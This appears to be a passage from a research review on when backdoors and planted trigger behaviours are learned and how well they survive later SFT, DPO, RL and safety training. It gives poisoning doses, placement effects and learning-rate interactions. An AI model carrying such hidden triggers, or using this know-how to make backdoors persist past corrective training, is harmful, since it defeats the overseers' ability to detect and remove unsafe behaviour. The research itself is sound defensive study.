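|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |

Allowing 32 attempts inflates the rates. On a single attempt, the largest model issued the command 50.9% of the time after RL. Models pretrained without the planted text never produced the command, with or without the trigger, so the behaviour came from that text.

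SFT raised the rate of this behaviour, and for the largest model the "persistence" through SFT comes to about 300%. Hu and colleagues explain that the base model had not yet learned the conversation format in which they tested it. The association was already in the weights, and SFT let the model act on it. The three 4-billion-parameter runs ranged from 1% to 85% after pretraining, yet all scored between 84% and 98% after SFT. A low rate in a base model is therefore poor evidence that it has learned little, and a persistence ratio calculated from such a rate means very little.

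DPO barely changed the rate, but it was also a very light stage, with three passes over 9,369 answer pairs (about 220 steps) at one fortieth of the SFT learning rate. Its data covered harmful conversation, not commands. The RL stage trained the model on commands, but no prompt contained the trigger, so the reward never applied directly to the planted command.

Larger models kept more of the behaviour in this experiment, whereas Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect of size only for repeating the prompt. Results also varied widely between runs. At 1.7 billion parameters, three runs that differed only in random seed finished SFT with rates of 29% to 87%, so one run of each order would not be enough to compare the orders.

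The style of the planted text mattered even more. With the same trigger, dose and training stages, a second style left the largest model at 3.2% after RL, compared with 92.7% for the first. This complicates comparisons of insertion points. Pretraining data consist mostly of documents and fine-tuning data mostly of conversations, so an experimenter who used the natural format at each stage would change the style of the text along with the order.

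### When during pretraining

Pretraining is long enough for timing within it to matter. Souly and colleagues tested this on Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers released saved states from throughout its training. They took the states at 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the 143,000 steps and trained each on up to ten batches of text containing the switch from English to German. They used the same low learning rate for all three to isolate the effect of earlier training.

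All three states reached a high triggered rate after four batches. They needed about the same number of batches when each used its original learning rate instead, although the earliest state learned more erratically. A model that had seen four times as much ordinary text learned the switch just as quickly.

This says how easily the model learns the behaviour at each point, not how long it keeps it. To measure how it fades, Souly and colleagues inserted the switch into the last of these states with five batches, then ran the remaining 995 steps of pretraining on clean text, about 2 billion tokens. The triggered rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps:

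$$r(t) \approx a - b \log t$$

Under this formula, each tenfold increase in training removes the same number of points. For example, a behaviour that loses 10 points between steps 10 and 100 loses another 10 by step 1,000 and another 10 by step 10,000. Most of the loss comes early, so a behaviour that has already had a lot of clean training loses little from a bit more.

If the curve held throughout pretraining, inserting the switch at the halfway point would add less than two of these tenfold losses compared with inserting it near the end. But that is a long way to extrapolate from 995 steps, and the learning rate is higher in the middle of pretraining, which could speed up the fading. Souly and colleagues' test of three mixtures, described earlier, started from the halfway state, but it mixed clean text into the planted batches, so comparing it with this run would not isolate the effect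 of timing.

Clean pretraining also made the behaviour more specific to its trigger. Just after insertion, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes caused the switch too. These false activations disappeared quickly during clean pretraining, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. A later stage can therefore make a conditional behaviour harder to notice before weakening it much.

In separate experiments, Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, to produce gibberish after a trigger. About 250 planted documents were enough at every size, but 100 were not. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, less than half the smallest dose that clearly survived assistant tuning in the 2024 study. Souly and colleagues did not train these models into assistants, so 250 is a threshold for learning the behaviour, and it may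 take more documents for the behaviour to survive assistant tuning.

### An assistant stage, then correction

The most direct evidence about an intervening assistant stage comes from a small experiment in an appendix to the same paper. Souly and colleagues took the Pythia model with the German switch and used German output to represent harmful output. A question in German represented a harmful request, which a safe model should answer in English. They built a "simulated alignment" set of 2,000 German questions with English answers.

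In one version, they trained the model on these corrective examples straight after insertion. In the other, they first trained it to follow instructions, using the 52,000 examples in Alpaca, a public dataset. Instruction tuning took 813 steps and the correction took 250. The triggered rate fell almost to zero in both cases.

Both versions use the same behaviour, starting model and corrective stage, and differ only in the assistant stage between insertion and correction. This isolates the effect of the assistant stage, whereas most experiments on early insertion run one fixed sequence and can't show what any particular stage contributes. If instruction tuning had built on the planted behaviour and entrenched it, the correction should have worked less well after that tuning, but there was no sign of this.

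However, the test would have missed a modest effect, because both rates were close to zero and left almost no room for a difference. Stopping the correction while the rates were still falling would have been more informative. The assistant stage was also light, using low-rank adapters (small sets of added weights) at a low learning rate, without DPO or RL. Full training on far more data might change the model's representations enough to protect the behaviour, or to weaken it before the correction began. Souly and colleagues also did not retrain the corrected models to see whether the German came back, so the correction could have suppressed the behaviour without removing it.

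The trigger made the model answer in German and the corrective data trained it not to, so the data may have been unusually well suited to removing this behaviour. Work on the Gaperon models, whose developers planted similar switches in pretraining, suggests why such training could work even if the corrective examples never included the trigger. Attention heads are components that carry information from one part of a text to another. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* compares the heads that respond most to the trigger with those that normally set the output language. Between three and six of the top ten were the same, whereas chance would produce almost no overlap. If Pythia works similarly, training it to avoid German would also weaken the mechanism the trigger uses.

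Researchers don't yet know whether harmful behaviours rely on existing parts of a model in the same way. Developers also can't target a hidden behaviour this closely with real safety data unless they already know or guess what it is. Souly and colleagues say they have not assessed whether planted behaviours survive realistic safety training.

### Unmatched comparisons with late insertion

A behaviour learned in pretraining can therefore survive SFT, DPO and RL that do not address it. None of these experiments shows that it lasts longer than the same behaviour taught after assistant tuning, because none includes a matched model trained that way. Souly and colleagues varied when identical examples appeared within fine-tuning, but did not move them from pretraining to a point after assistant tuning.

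Pretraining text doesn't always shift the finished model in the expected direction. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested general tendencies with no trigger. It found that a model pretrained on extra text about misaligned AI was less misaligned than the baseline after both went through the same later training.

Comparisons across experiments give different answers depending on which two we choose. Souly and colleagues also ran the simulated alignment test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a finished assistant to which they had added the German switch by fine-tuning. About 100 corrective examples brought its triggered rate below 30%, but further correction did not eliminate the behaviour. Late insertion therefore looks more durable when we compare this result with Pythia's near-zero rates. But GPT-3.5 Turbo is a different model, it received at most 1,000 corrective examples instead of 2,000, and OpenAI does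 not disclose how its fine-tuning service changes the weights.

A second pair of results, by contrast, appears to show that behaviours planted earlier last longer, but the match between the behaviour and the later training data explains these results at least as well. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor inserted during SFT that clean DPO switched off in models of three sizes, whereas DPO hardly affected the pretraining backdoor studied by Hu and colleagues. Both experiments used preference data from HH-RLHF, which addresses harmful requests but not computer commands. The SFT backdoor seems to have concerned harmful requests, while the pretraining backdoor concerned computer commands. When Zhang and colleagues planted compliance with harmful requests in pretraining, that behaviour also failed to survive training on HH-RLHF.

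*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* comes closest to a comparison within one model, although it has no assistant stage. Its Gaperon model learned the language switches over the whole of pretraining, but the later behaviours in only 50 steps. The researchers then trained the model to ignore one trigger at a time by including it in 1% of the text and following it with an ordinary continuation. Twenty steps of this training removed the language switches, and the researchers used the same procedure for the later behaviours. In a Llama model with behaviours inserted by continued pretraining, 20 steps on text without triggers did not change how often the triggers produced those behaviours.

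## Early exposure, last exposure and differences that show only later

Two experiments from 2026 come closer to a matched comparison of early and late training, using ordinary skills and habits instead of planted behaviours. In both, models that performed almost identically after one stage lost very different amounts of that performance in the next. The results seem to support conflicting explanations, early exposure to the relevant data in one experiment and the last text used in training before assistant tuning in the other.

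Two models can give the same outputs on a test and still respond differently to later training, because training changes their weights, which can differ even when the outputs match. In the two-weight example, late insertion and joint training gave the same output until the safety stage, which weakened only the late-inserted behaviour.

### Target data mixed into pretraining

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, trained models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters in three stages. Pretraining used general web text. A target stage then trained the models on either text about music or instruction-following examples. A later stage trained them on something else, such as chemistry, which weakened the target skill. The main variable was λ, the fraction of the target data also included in pretraining, which ranged from none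 to one full pass.

They compared two losses on held-out target text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{im}} = \mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{post}};\, D_{\text{post}}) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}} = \mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{ft}};\, D_{\text{post}})$$

The immediate loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{im}}$ measures how badly the model predicts that text right after the target stage. The retained loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}}$ measures the same thing after the later stage, so the increase from the first to the second measures how much the model forgot.

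In one experiment, every model trained on music until its loss on held-out music stopped improving. The loss at that point barely changed with λ, whether the music dataset had 30, 150 or 300 million tokens. After fine-tuning on chemistry, however, the models with more early exposure predicted music better.

Models with a higher λ had also seen more music in total, which could explain the result. Feng and colleagues therefore ran a version with a fixed budget, in which each model saw the music data exactly once, with a fraction λ in pretraining and the rest in the target stage. This time, moving music into pretraining made the models worse at music before the chemistry stage (higher immediate loss) but still made them better at it afterwards (lower retained loss).

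Feng and colleagues conclude that splitting the music between pretraining and the target stage is best, which is a sensible compromise for a developer who cares about both losses. But they also describe the retained loss as falling consistently as λ, the share of music used in pretraining, rises. By that description, putting all the music into pretraining would be best for retention alone. The firmer finding is that saving it all for the target stage gave the worst retention.

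The models that trained on all their music in the target stage, immediately before the chemistry, forgot more of it than the models that had trained on some of it earlier, although recency should have favoured them. Early exposure may not be the whole reason, because the early music was spread thinly through general text, the late music came in one concentrated block, and the two stages used different learning rates.

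At 135 million parameters, early exposure had an advantage in all four combinations of target and later data, across a wide range of training settings. At 1 billion parameters, the advantage held for music. Early exposure did not noticeably improve the trade-off between keeping the old skill and learning the new one for the original instruction dataset, but it did for a newer and more varied one. The later stage was always supervised training, so the experiments don't cover DPO or RL.

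Introducing data early doesn't always help. Other researchers repeated small specialist datasets throughout the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model, then fine-tuned it on the same data. Compared with fine-tuning alone, this reduced the final loss by 2.0% on symbolic music, 1.5% on mathematical proofs and 0.8% on chemistry, which is closer to ordinary web text. With 300 million tokens of music, the benefit lasted through 200 billion tokens of pretraining, but with 30 million or fewer, a long pretraining run repeated each passage so often that the model began to memorise it, and the benefit shrank or became a loss. For the 30-million-token dataset, holding the music back until the last tenth of pretraining worked better. The researchers measured these losses straight after fine-tuning, with no later stage, so the results show when early data helps a model learn a subject but not how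 long the learning lasts.

### Specialised features

To explain why early exposure helps, Feng and colleagues analyse a network with two layers and no nonlinear steps. Its output is $W_1 W_2 x$, and the correct answer at each stage $t$ is $A^t x$ for some matrix $A^t$. They assume that these matrices share the same underlying directions:

$$A^t = U\,\Sigma_t\,V^{\top}$$

Here $U$ and $V$ are fixed and $\Sigma_t$ is diagonal. Each direction then has a single number, its strength, which the network has to match, and we can follow the directions one at a time. The analysis calls them features and divides them into three kinds:

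| Feature | Pretraining | Target stage | Later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Used | Used, same strength | Used, same strength |
| Inconsistent | Used | Used, different strength | Used, different strength from the target stage |
| Specialised | Absent from the inputs | Used | Absent from the inputs |

Suppose the network represents one feature's strength as a product $ab$, with one weight from each of two layers, and the correct strength is $s$. The slope of the squared error is $2b(ab - s)$ with respect to $a$ and $2a(ab - s)$ with respect to $b$. If $a$ and $b$ are both zero, both slopes are zero, so the feature stays at zero no matter how useful it would be. Pretraining starts with tiny nonzero weights, and the features with the strongest signal grow first.

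Ordinary pretraining gives a specialised feature no signal, so the feature stays at practically zero. The network can't use it in the target stage and has to fit the new data by changing inconsistent features, which the target and later stages need at different strengths. The later stage then changes those features again, which damages the target skill.

Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of pretraining comes from the target data, where the specialised feature has strength $\beta$, so that its signal in pretraining is $\alpha\beta$. If this is large enough, the network learns the feature during pretraining and the target stage builds on it. The later data do not vary along that feature, so they produce no gradient along it and leave it unchanged.

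A small example with invented numbers illustrates the difference, using one inconsistent feature and one specialised feature. The target stage trains them towards strengths of 1 and 3 respectively. Pretraining and the later stage train the inconsistent feature towards 0.1 and never use the specialised one. With early exposure, one tenth of the pretraining data is target data.

| | Strengths after target stage | Error on target | Strengths after later stage | Error on target |
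|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early exposure | (1, 0) | 9 | (0.1, 0) | 9.81 |
| Early exposure | (0, 3) | 1 | (0, 3) | 1 |

The early-exposed network forgets nothing, partly because it never learned the inconsistent feature. In the formal proof, pretraining stops once a set number of the strongest features have grown, and in the mixture the specialised feature takes the inconsistent feature's place. Early exposure also gives a lower error in the example before the later stage (1 against 9), whereas the language models were about equal at that point, so the theory explains the difference in forgetting better than it explains the initial match.

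Two of the formal conditions also conflict. One is that the specialised strength must be less than half the gap between the values an inconsistent feature needs for pretraining and for the target stage. The other is that the specialised feature must outweigh the inconsistent ones in the mixture, which is possible only if its strength is greater than that whole gap. The argument still works without the first condition if the target stage reaches an exact fit. The assumption that later data leave some features completely untouched is more doubtful, because a real language model's tasks share so much.

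Feng and colleagues also looked for signs of the same effect in OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose pretraining they did not control. They fine-tuned its SFT version on chemistry and measured its forgetting on 50,000 of its SFT examples. It forgot least on examples that the base model could already predict well. Among examples that the SFT model predicted equally well, forgetting on these familiar ones was about a quarter of that on unfamiliar ones. This fits the theory, although familiar examples may differ in other ways too.

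Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, looked for separate pathways inside two-layer transformers trained to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples in the prompt. Some networks saw both tasks equally often throughout training. Others began with 90% of one task and moved gradually to an even mixture. In the networks that started unevenly, disabling one attention block cut accuracy on copying the first symbol to 2% and left accuracy on the last symbol at 99%. In the evenly trained networks that had learned both tasks, disabling the same block lowered accuracy on both.

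The separation affected later training. When the researchers fine-tuned the networks to refuse one task, the evenly trained networks also began refusing the other, but the unevenly trained ones largely didn't. This supports the idea that pretraining can give a skill its own pathway. It also suggests that mixing doesn't always create one, since mixing the tasks evenly produced a shared pathway here. Feng and colleagues' mixtures were very uneven, with music making up at most about 3% of pretraining.

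### The last text before assistant tuning

The second experiment changed the text models were trained on just before assistant tuning. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of an OLMo 2 1B checkpoint that had been pretrained on about 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source: general web text, web text with a different filter, prose about norms and how models should behave, safety text (harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers), mathematical web pages, and synthetic educational text.

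All six models then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, and the same DPO, which used 60,000 answer pairs to reward helpfulness. Lu and colleagues measured how much DPO weakened each model's refusal of harmful requests.

After SFT, the web-text model refused 89.5% of harmful requests on average and the safety-text model 88.2%. DPO then lowered these rates by 32.2 and 24.0 points, to about 57% and 64%. The web-text model therefore kept 64% of its post-SFT refusal rate, and the safety-text model kept 73%. The safety text did not make the model refuse more after SFT, but it affected how much refusal survived DPO.

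Some of the benefit came from extra training of any kind, since a model that skipped the additional 500 million tokens lost 37.8 points. The content also mattered. The prose about norms contained more refusal phrases than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, so copying stock phrases is a poor explanation for the benefit. Synthetic educational text gave partial protection, so safety text is not the only kind that slows the erosion. After DPO, the model trained on the educational text had an overall refusal rate statistically indistinguishable from that of the safety-text model.

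The order test used two 500-million-token blocks, one of safety text and one of filtered web text. One model read the safety text last and another read it first, and then both went through the usual SFT and DPO. The figures are the points of refusal lost during DPO on three sets of harmful requests:

| Test | Safety text last | Safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
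| XSTest-unsafe | 34.8 | 50.7 |

Training on the safety text last gave an average advantage of 15 points. Both models were trained on the same text in the same amounts, so total exposure cannot explain the gap. The model trained on the safety text first lost refusals about as fast as models trained only on web text.

The protection also held under RL. Lu and colleagues trained the web-text and safety-text models with RL to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but the web-text model lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety-text model lost 6.1. On a second arithmetic task, the web-text model lost 18.2 points and the safety-text model lost 10.5. The safety-text version of a different open model, Pythia-1B, also lost less refusal under DPO, 10.5 points compared with 25.3 for the web-text version.

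The effect shrank as the block of safety text became a smaller fraction of the training before it:

| Earlier training | Size of 500-million-token block relative to it | Points of refusal saved |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion tokens | 1.02% | 9.1 |
| 504 billion tokens | 0.099% | 3.0 |
| 4 trillion tokens | 0.0125% | about 0.5 |

The middle figure has a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so it could easily be zero. The models with more pretraining were also more mature, which might make them harder to influence whatever the dose. To separate these explanations, Lu and colleagues kept the 49-billion-token checkpoint and shrank the block. A block of 50 million tokens still had a clear effect, but one of 5 million had almost none. The same 500 million tokens had very different effects at different checkpoints, whereas Souly and colleagues found that learning a backdoor depends mainly on the absolute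 number of planted examples. The amount of data needed to protect a behaviour may therefore follow a different rule from the amount needed to learn one.

Much of what the safety-text model kept was a general readiness to refuse, even when a request was harmless and merely sounded dangerous. In one test, its refusal of such requests fell 13.5 points less than the web-text model's, but its refusal of the clearly harmful requests in AdvBench fell only 3.1 points less. A separate classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' answers were. The extra needless refusals did not appear in Pythia, so they may be avoidable.

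Lu and colleagues did not find the cause. DPO changed the two models' weights by almost exactly the same amount, which rules out the explanation that it changed the safety-text model less. A check of the internal direction associated with refusal also showed no clear difference between them.

The six models were also not perfectly matched at the start. An analysis of variance on their refusal rates after SFT, with three runs of each model, gives an F statistic of 3.3, slightly above the usual 5% threshold of 3.1. The differences were small, and the safety-text model started below the web-text one, so they do not explain the main result. But finding no significant difference in pairwise tests on three runs is weak evidence that the models are the same.

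The three runs repeated only SFT, DPO and evaluation from a shared starting point, so the error bars leave out variation from the 500-million-token block. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) shows why this might matter. Two copies of a model with an imperceptible difference took almost independent training steps on the same data from some checkpoints, but their steps agreed to within 4% from others. The resulting differences in held-out loss stayed small, and the agreement between OLMo and Pythia makes chance less likely, but several runs of each block would be a stronger test.

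### Why both results can hold

The two experiments use the word "early" for different things:

| | Feng and colleagues | Lu and colleagues' order test |
|---|---|---|
| What moved | The target data | Text about safety, while the refusal examples stayed in SFT |
| The comparison | Target data mixed into pretraining, or left out of it | Safety text in the last block of pretraining, or the one before |
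| Taught again? | Yes, unless the whole budget went into pretraining | Every model learned refusal during SFT |
| What came before the next lesson | Very little, because the mixture ran through pretraining | 500 million tokens of web text if the safety text came first |

In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the early-exposed models trained on music throughout pretraining, so they had both early and recent exposure when the target stage began, while the other models had neither. The result shows that including the target data in pretraining helps, but not that the beginning of pretraining is a better place for it than the end. Lu and colleagues tested position within pretraining directly and found that the later block mattered more. Training on relevant text before the target stage can therefore help a model, but the benefit can be lost if too much unrelated text comes in between.

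The theory of specialised features does not easily explain the washing-out. If the safety text had created features that ordinary web text doesn't use, 500 million tokens of web text should have left them intact. One short block may not have been enough to form such features, or web text may contain enough conflict and danger to disturb them. The protection may also work in some other way, since the safety text did not teach the refusals that it later protected. Training on interleaved safety and web text would help to choose between these explanations. If this protected refusals as well as safety text alone did, the problem with putting safety text first would be the gap before SFT.

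In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) report a longer run, in which they pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They introduced safety data at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or not at all. The data then continued to the end, so every model that received them had seen some recently. After assistant tuning and a round of fine-tuning on mathematics, the model that received safety data from 20% onwards gave the fewest harmful answers under ordinary sampling. The model that received them from the start did no better, although it had seen more safety data and seen it just as recently. This result supports neither starting as early as possible nor starting as late as possible.

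The best time to start adding safety data also depended on how the model generated text. Starting from the beginning worked best with a search method that discards continuations likely to be unsafe. Sam and colleagues suggest that this method relies on a strong association between unsafe text and a warning marker, and that longer training strengthens this association. They also suggest that ordinary sampling may benefit more from safety data added once the model has a grasp of language. They did not test either explanation.

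The learning rate affects how much the most recent data influence the model. Chen (2026), in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the same problems written under two conflicting conventions, changing only the order. Across eight orders that alternated between the conventions, the share of answers in one convention varied by 22 percentage points when the learning rate stayed constant. When the learning rate decayed towards zero, the variation fell to 4 points, too little to measure reliably. Order had a large effect under both schedules when the model trained on all of one convention and then all of the other. Lu and colleagues' blocks resemble that last case, so decaying the learning rate towards zero might not have removed their effect. But in an experiment that alternates short blocks, the schedule alone could determine whether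 order appears to matter.

### From music and refusals to hidden triggers

None of these experiments taught a model to do something only when given a secret phrase. The music results are the closest guide to early insertion, but the resemblance is limited. In most runs, the models were trained on the music again in the target stage, which could build on whatever pretraining had started. A behaviour hidden in pretraining data is normally not trained again. Only the runs that did all the music training in pretraining match that situation, and they had no assistant tuning between the music and the chemistry.

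Music also made up a larger share of pretraining, about 0.3% to 3% in the runs that used a full pass, than the planted text in the pretraining experiments described earlier, which was 0.1% or less. The linear theory doesn't rule out an effect at that level, because the signal depends on both the fraction of the data and the strength of the pattern, and a phrase that always precedes gibberish is a very strong pattern. But nobody has measured whether so little planted text creates features that later training doesn't change.

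A trigger fits one part of the theory better than music does. Safety data are unlikely to contain a secret phrase by accident, so later training may have little direct effect on the part of the network that recognises it. The response is more exposed to later training. In Gaperon, the switch to German seems to share attention heads with ordinary language selection, and training on ordinary text can change those heads. If recognition and response weaken at different speeds, a model could stop responding to a trigger while still recognising it. The behaviour would then be suppressed and easy to bring back. This is only a hypothesis, but it predicts that early and late insertion might differ more in how quickly the behaviour returns than in how often the trigger works after safety training.

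Refusal is a conditional behaviour in the broad sense, since a harmful request triggers it. But harmful requests are a wide category that models encounter constantly, and the behaviour that later training weakens here is a desired one. Lu and colleagues' result therefore applies more directly to the durability of safety training than to that of a backdoor. It also concerns text that a model is trained on before it learns the behaviour. An equivalent test for a planted behaviour would vary the pretraining text, insert the same behaviour afterwards, and measure whether it fades at different rates.

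Bruijns and colleagues come closer to triggers in a second experiment, which used an artificial language of short personal profiles. Rules linked the details in each profile, so a person called Bob, for instance, had to be a builder. For one group of networks, 40% of profiles broke the rules throughout pretraining. For another, the share rose steadily from 5% to 80%, with the same total exposure. All the networks then trained only on profiles that followed the rules.

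When the networks wrote profiles freely, both groups almost never broke the rules. The researchers then gave them prompts that met a rule's condition, such as the name Bob, and measured how likely they were to break the rule. The networks with a constant 40% were more likely to do so than those that had seen mostly rule-following text at first and a great deal of rule-breaking text just before fine-tuning. In this case, behaviour learned early survived fine-tuning better than behaviour learned just before it.

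Fine-tuning addressed these rules directly, and nobody had planted the rule-breaking behind a trigger. The experiment still shows a practical problem for any comparison of insertion points. Two models can look equally well corrected if free samples rarely contain the condition under which the models behave differently. A fair comparison has to present that condition deliberately and often.

In Chen's experiment, by contrast, order had almost no effect when a marker in each prompt named the required convention. The marker let the model keep both conventions and switch between them, whereas without it, order helped determine which one became the default. A trigger works in much the same way as a marker, so order may matter less for a clearly marked conditional behaviour than for a general tendency, at least when training on the behaviours ends. Chen did not train the models further, so the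 experiment does not show whether the marked conventions would also have eroded at the same rate.

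## The same examples placed first, last or spread throughout fine-tuning

The most direct way to test the effect of order is to move a behaviour's examples around within one training run while changing nothing else. Souly and colleagues came closest to this when they gave a model the same examples at the start of fine-tuning, at the end, or spread throughout.

The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant. All three placements therefore came after assistant tuning, and "first" only means first in an extra round of training. The results can't show what would have happened if the model had learned the behaviour before it became an assistant.

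### The placement experiment

Souly and colleagues trained models to comply with a harmful request when a trigger phrase followed it. Each training set contained ordinary instructions with ordinary answers, harmful requests with the trigger and a compliant answer, and the same number of harmful requests with no trigger and a refusal. They kept only harmful requests that Llama already refused, so the trigger had to override an existing tendency to refuse. They trained on 1,000 or 10,000 examples in total, in one pass at a constant learning rate, and report the median of five runs per setting.

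| Where the harmful requests came | Triggered rate at the end of fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly | Highest overall |
| All at the end | Similarly high with 100 or more triggered examples, but 20 had no effect |
| All at the start | Low in most runs, but 20 examples had some effect |

The pattern was similar at both sizes. Souly and colleagues say that 20 examples at the start were "sufficient", but also that early placement was mostly ineffective. Both can be true if "sufficient" means that some of the behaviour remained at the end, since they say later training did not completely remove what the 20 examples had taught. They tested fewer example counts for early and late placement than for even mixing, so 20 and 100 are rough thresholds.

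Only early placement tested whether the behaviour survived a later stage of training. The model learned the behaviour and then trained on ordinary instructions, so its final rate reflects both learning and forgetting. With late placement, training stopped as soon as the model had seen the triggered examples. Even mixing had no later stage either, so we don't know how well the behaviour would have survived one under these two placements.

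Souly and colleagues followed early placement of the triggered examples with a much longer run of ordinary instructions. After 100,000 of these instructions, the triggered rate was close to zero however many triggered examples the model had seen. This untargeted training stopped the behaviour even though the instructions contained no harmful requests. The researchers did not retrain the models to see whether the behaviour came back, so it may only have been suppressed.

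### Why 20 examples worked only at the start

Souly and colleagues call the gap between early and late placement a sign of path dependence. They suggest that training on ordinary instructions changes the weights in a way that makes the behaviour harder to learn, but say they have no good explanation for this. Late placement needed fewer triggered examples in the 1,000-example runs than in the 10,000-example runs, which supports their suggestion because the smaller runs had less ordinary training beforehand.

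Even mixing may have succeeded because it gives the model far more separate updates on the behaviour, which would be a simpler explanation than the order of the examples. Training updated the weights once per batch of 32 examples. If 20 triggered examples and their 20 matching refusals come together, they fill little more than one batch, so the model gets about two updates from them. If they are scattered among 10,000 examples, the 20 triggered ones fall in about 19 different batches, so the model gets about 19 updates from them.

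This does not explain the difference between the start and the end, since the model gets about two updates either way. The optimiser, AdamW, might explain it because it keeps running averages of past gradients. With common settings, only about a tenth of a new gradient takes effect in its own step, and most of the rest follows over the next 20 or so steps. If training ends straight after the triggered examples, most of their effect never reaches the weights. At the start of training there are no earlier gradients to average with, so the first one takes effect at full strength.

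If Souly and colleagues used AdamW here, this could partly explain why 20 late examples failed and 100, enough for six or seven updates, succeeded. It would not explain why late placement needed more examples after a longer run of ordinary instructions, so their own explanation may also be right. Adding a few ordinary batches after the late examples would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the triggered rate then rose, the cause would be the optimiser.

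### Position and step size

All of these runs used a constant learning rate. When Souly and colleagues repeated them with a rate that fell steadily from the same starting value, spreading the examples evenly throughout training worked about as well as before, but placing them last failed. They attribute this failure to the small updates at the end of training. If the rate falls to zero, it averages 1% of its starting value over the last 200 of 10,000 examples.

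The learning rate also affects how many examples a model needs. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 20 triggered examples to switch to German more than 80% of the time at the highest learning rate tested, and 90 at a learning rate 16 times lower. So if the learning rate falls during fine-tuning, a comparison of early and late placement changes how strongly each example affects training as well as where it appears.

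Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, varied position under both kinds of schedule. They studied canaries, which are invented secrets that researchers add to training data to test whether a model memorises them. Each canary paired a made-up bank customer with a four-digit code and appeared eight times, in the first, middle or last fifth of fine-tuning. They then hid the code, ranked all 10,000 possible codes by how likely the model thought each one, and converted the rank $r$ of the right one into a score called exposure:

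$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 10{,}000 - \log_2 r$$

A code ranked first scores 13.29, and one in the middle of the list scores 1. At a constant learning rate, the model memorized later canaries best. Under cosine decay, which lowers the rate along a smooth curve, it barely memorized the last canaries.

Two opposing effects can produce this reversal. A late example has less training after it to overwrite it, but under a decaying schedule it also gets a smaller step. Chen uses the same two quantities to explain when order matters. In the simplest version, a later step of size $\eta_s$ removes a fraction $\lambda\eta_s$ of what the model learned before it, where $\lambda$ is a constant. The example at step $t$ then counts towards the final model with a weight of roughly

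$$w_t = \eta_t \prod_{s>t} (1 - \lambda \eta_s)$$

The table compares these weights, calculated for the middle of each fifth, with the median exposures that Schwarzschild and colleagues measured. The weights assume that both schedules start at the same rate. They also assume an illustrative $\lambda$, at which the model retains about 14% of what it learned at the start after a full run at the constant rate.

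| Position | Constant rate: weight | Constant rate: exposure | Cosine decay: weight | Cosine decay: exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 0.17 | 3.68 | 0.44 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 0.37 | 8.74 | 0.42 | 8.16 |
| Last fifth | 0.82 | 13.29 | 0.02 | 1.32 |

Exposure is a logarithmic score with a ceiling, so only the shapes are comparable. But the formula shows how the same rule can favour late examples under one schedule and early ones under another.

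Schwarzschild and colleagues chose the two training recipes for their performance on the banking task, so the recipes may differ in more than the schedule. In a second experiment, on models that read screenshots, they matched the peak learning rates. In all four models, later canaries were again remembered better at a constant rate and worse under cosine decay. These experiments tested what a model remembers at the end of one run, with no later training stage.

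Research on ordinary training data has produced similar results. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) derives the best placement for a fixed amount of target data in a simplified model of training. All of it should come last if the learning rate is constant, but this can be a poor choice if the rate decays steeply enough. Early experiments in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also found that, under a cosine learning rate schedule, saving the target data for the end worked worse than spreading it evenly.

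### How densely the examples appear

Moving all the examples to one end of training also packs them together. Souly and colleagues studied the effect of packing separately, using Pythia-6.9B and the switch from English to German. They varied the share of planted text in each batch that contained any (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often those batches occurred (every step, every second step or every fifth step).

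The gap between planted batches had little effect on how well the model learned the switch. But the model needed more planted examples when each batch contained more of them. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on the behaviour, and denser batches provide fewer updates for the same number of examples. The calculation for Llama above relies on the same idea.

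Packing may also affect persistence. The three mixtures described earlier faded at different speeds, and their planted batches differed in density and frequency. Packing might therefore make an evenly mixed behaviour fade more slowly or more quickly than a concentrated one.

Spacing also mattered for canaries in Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiments, where the model saw some canaries only twice. The second appearance came at about the same point in training for each of these, and exposure was higher when the two appearances were 125 updates apart than when they were 16 apart. Under cosine decay, a wider gap also puts the first appearance at a higher learning rate, which might fully explain the difference.

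### The case for teaching the behaviour together with other skills

There are two reasons to expect a behaviour to last longer when a model learns it alongside ordinary tasks. First, joint training leaves later training less to correct, which is why it did better in the two-weight example. Second, the model sees prompts with and without the trigger during the same period and can learn to tell them apart.

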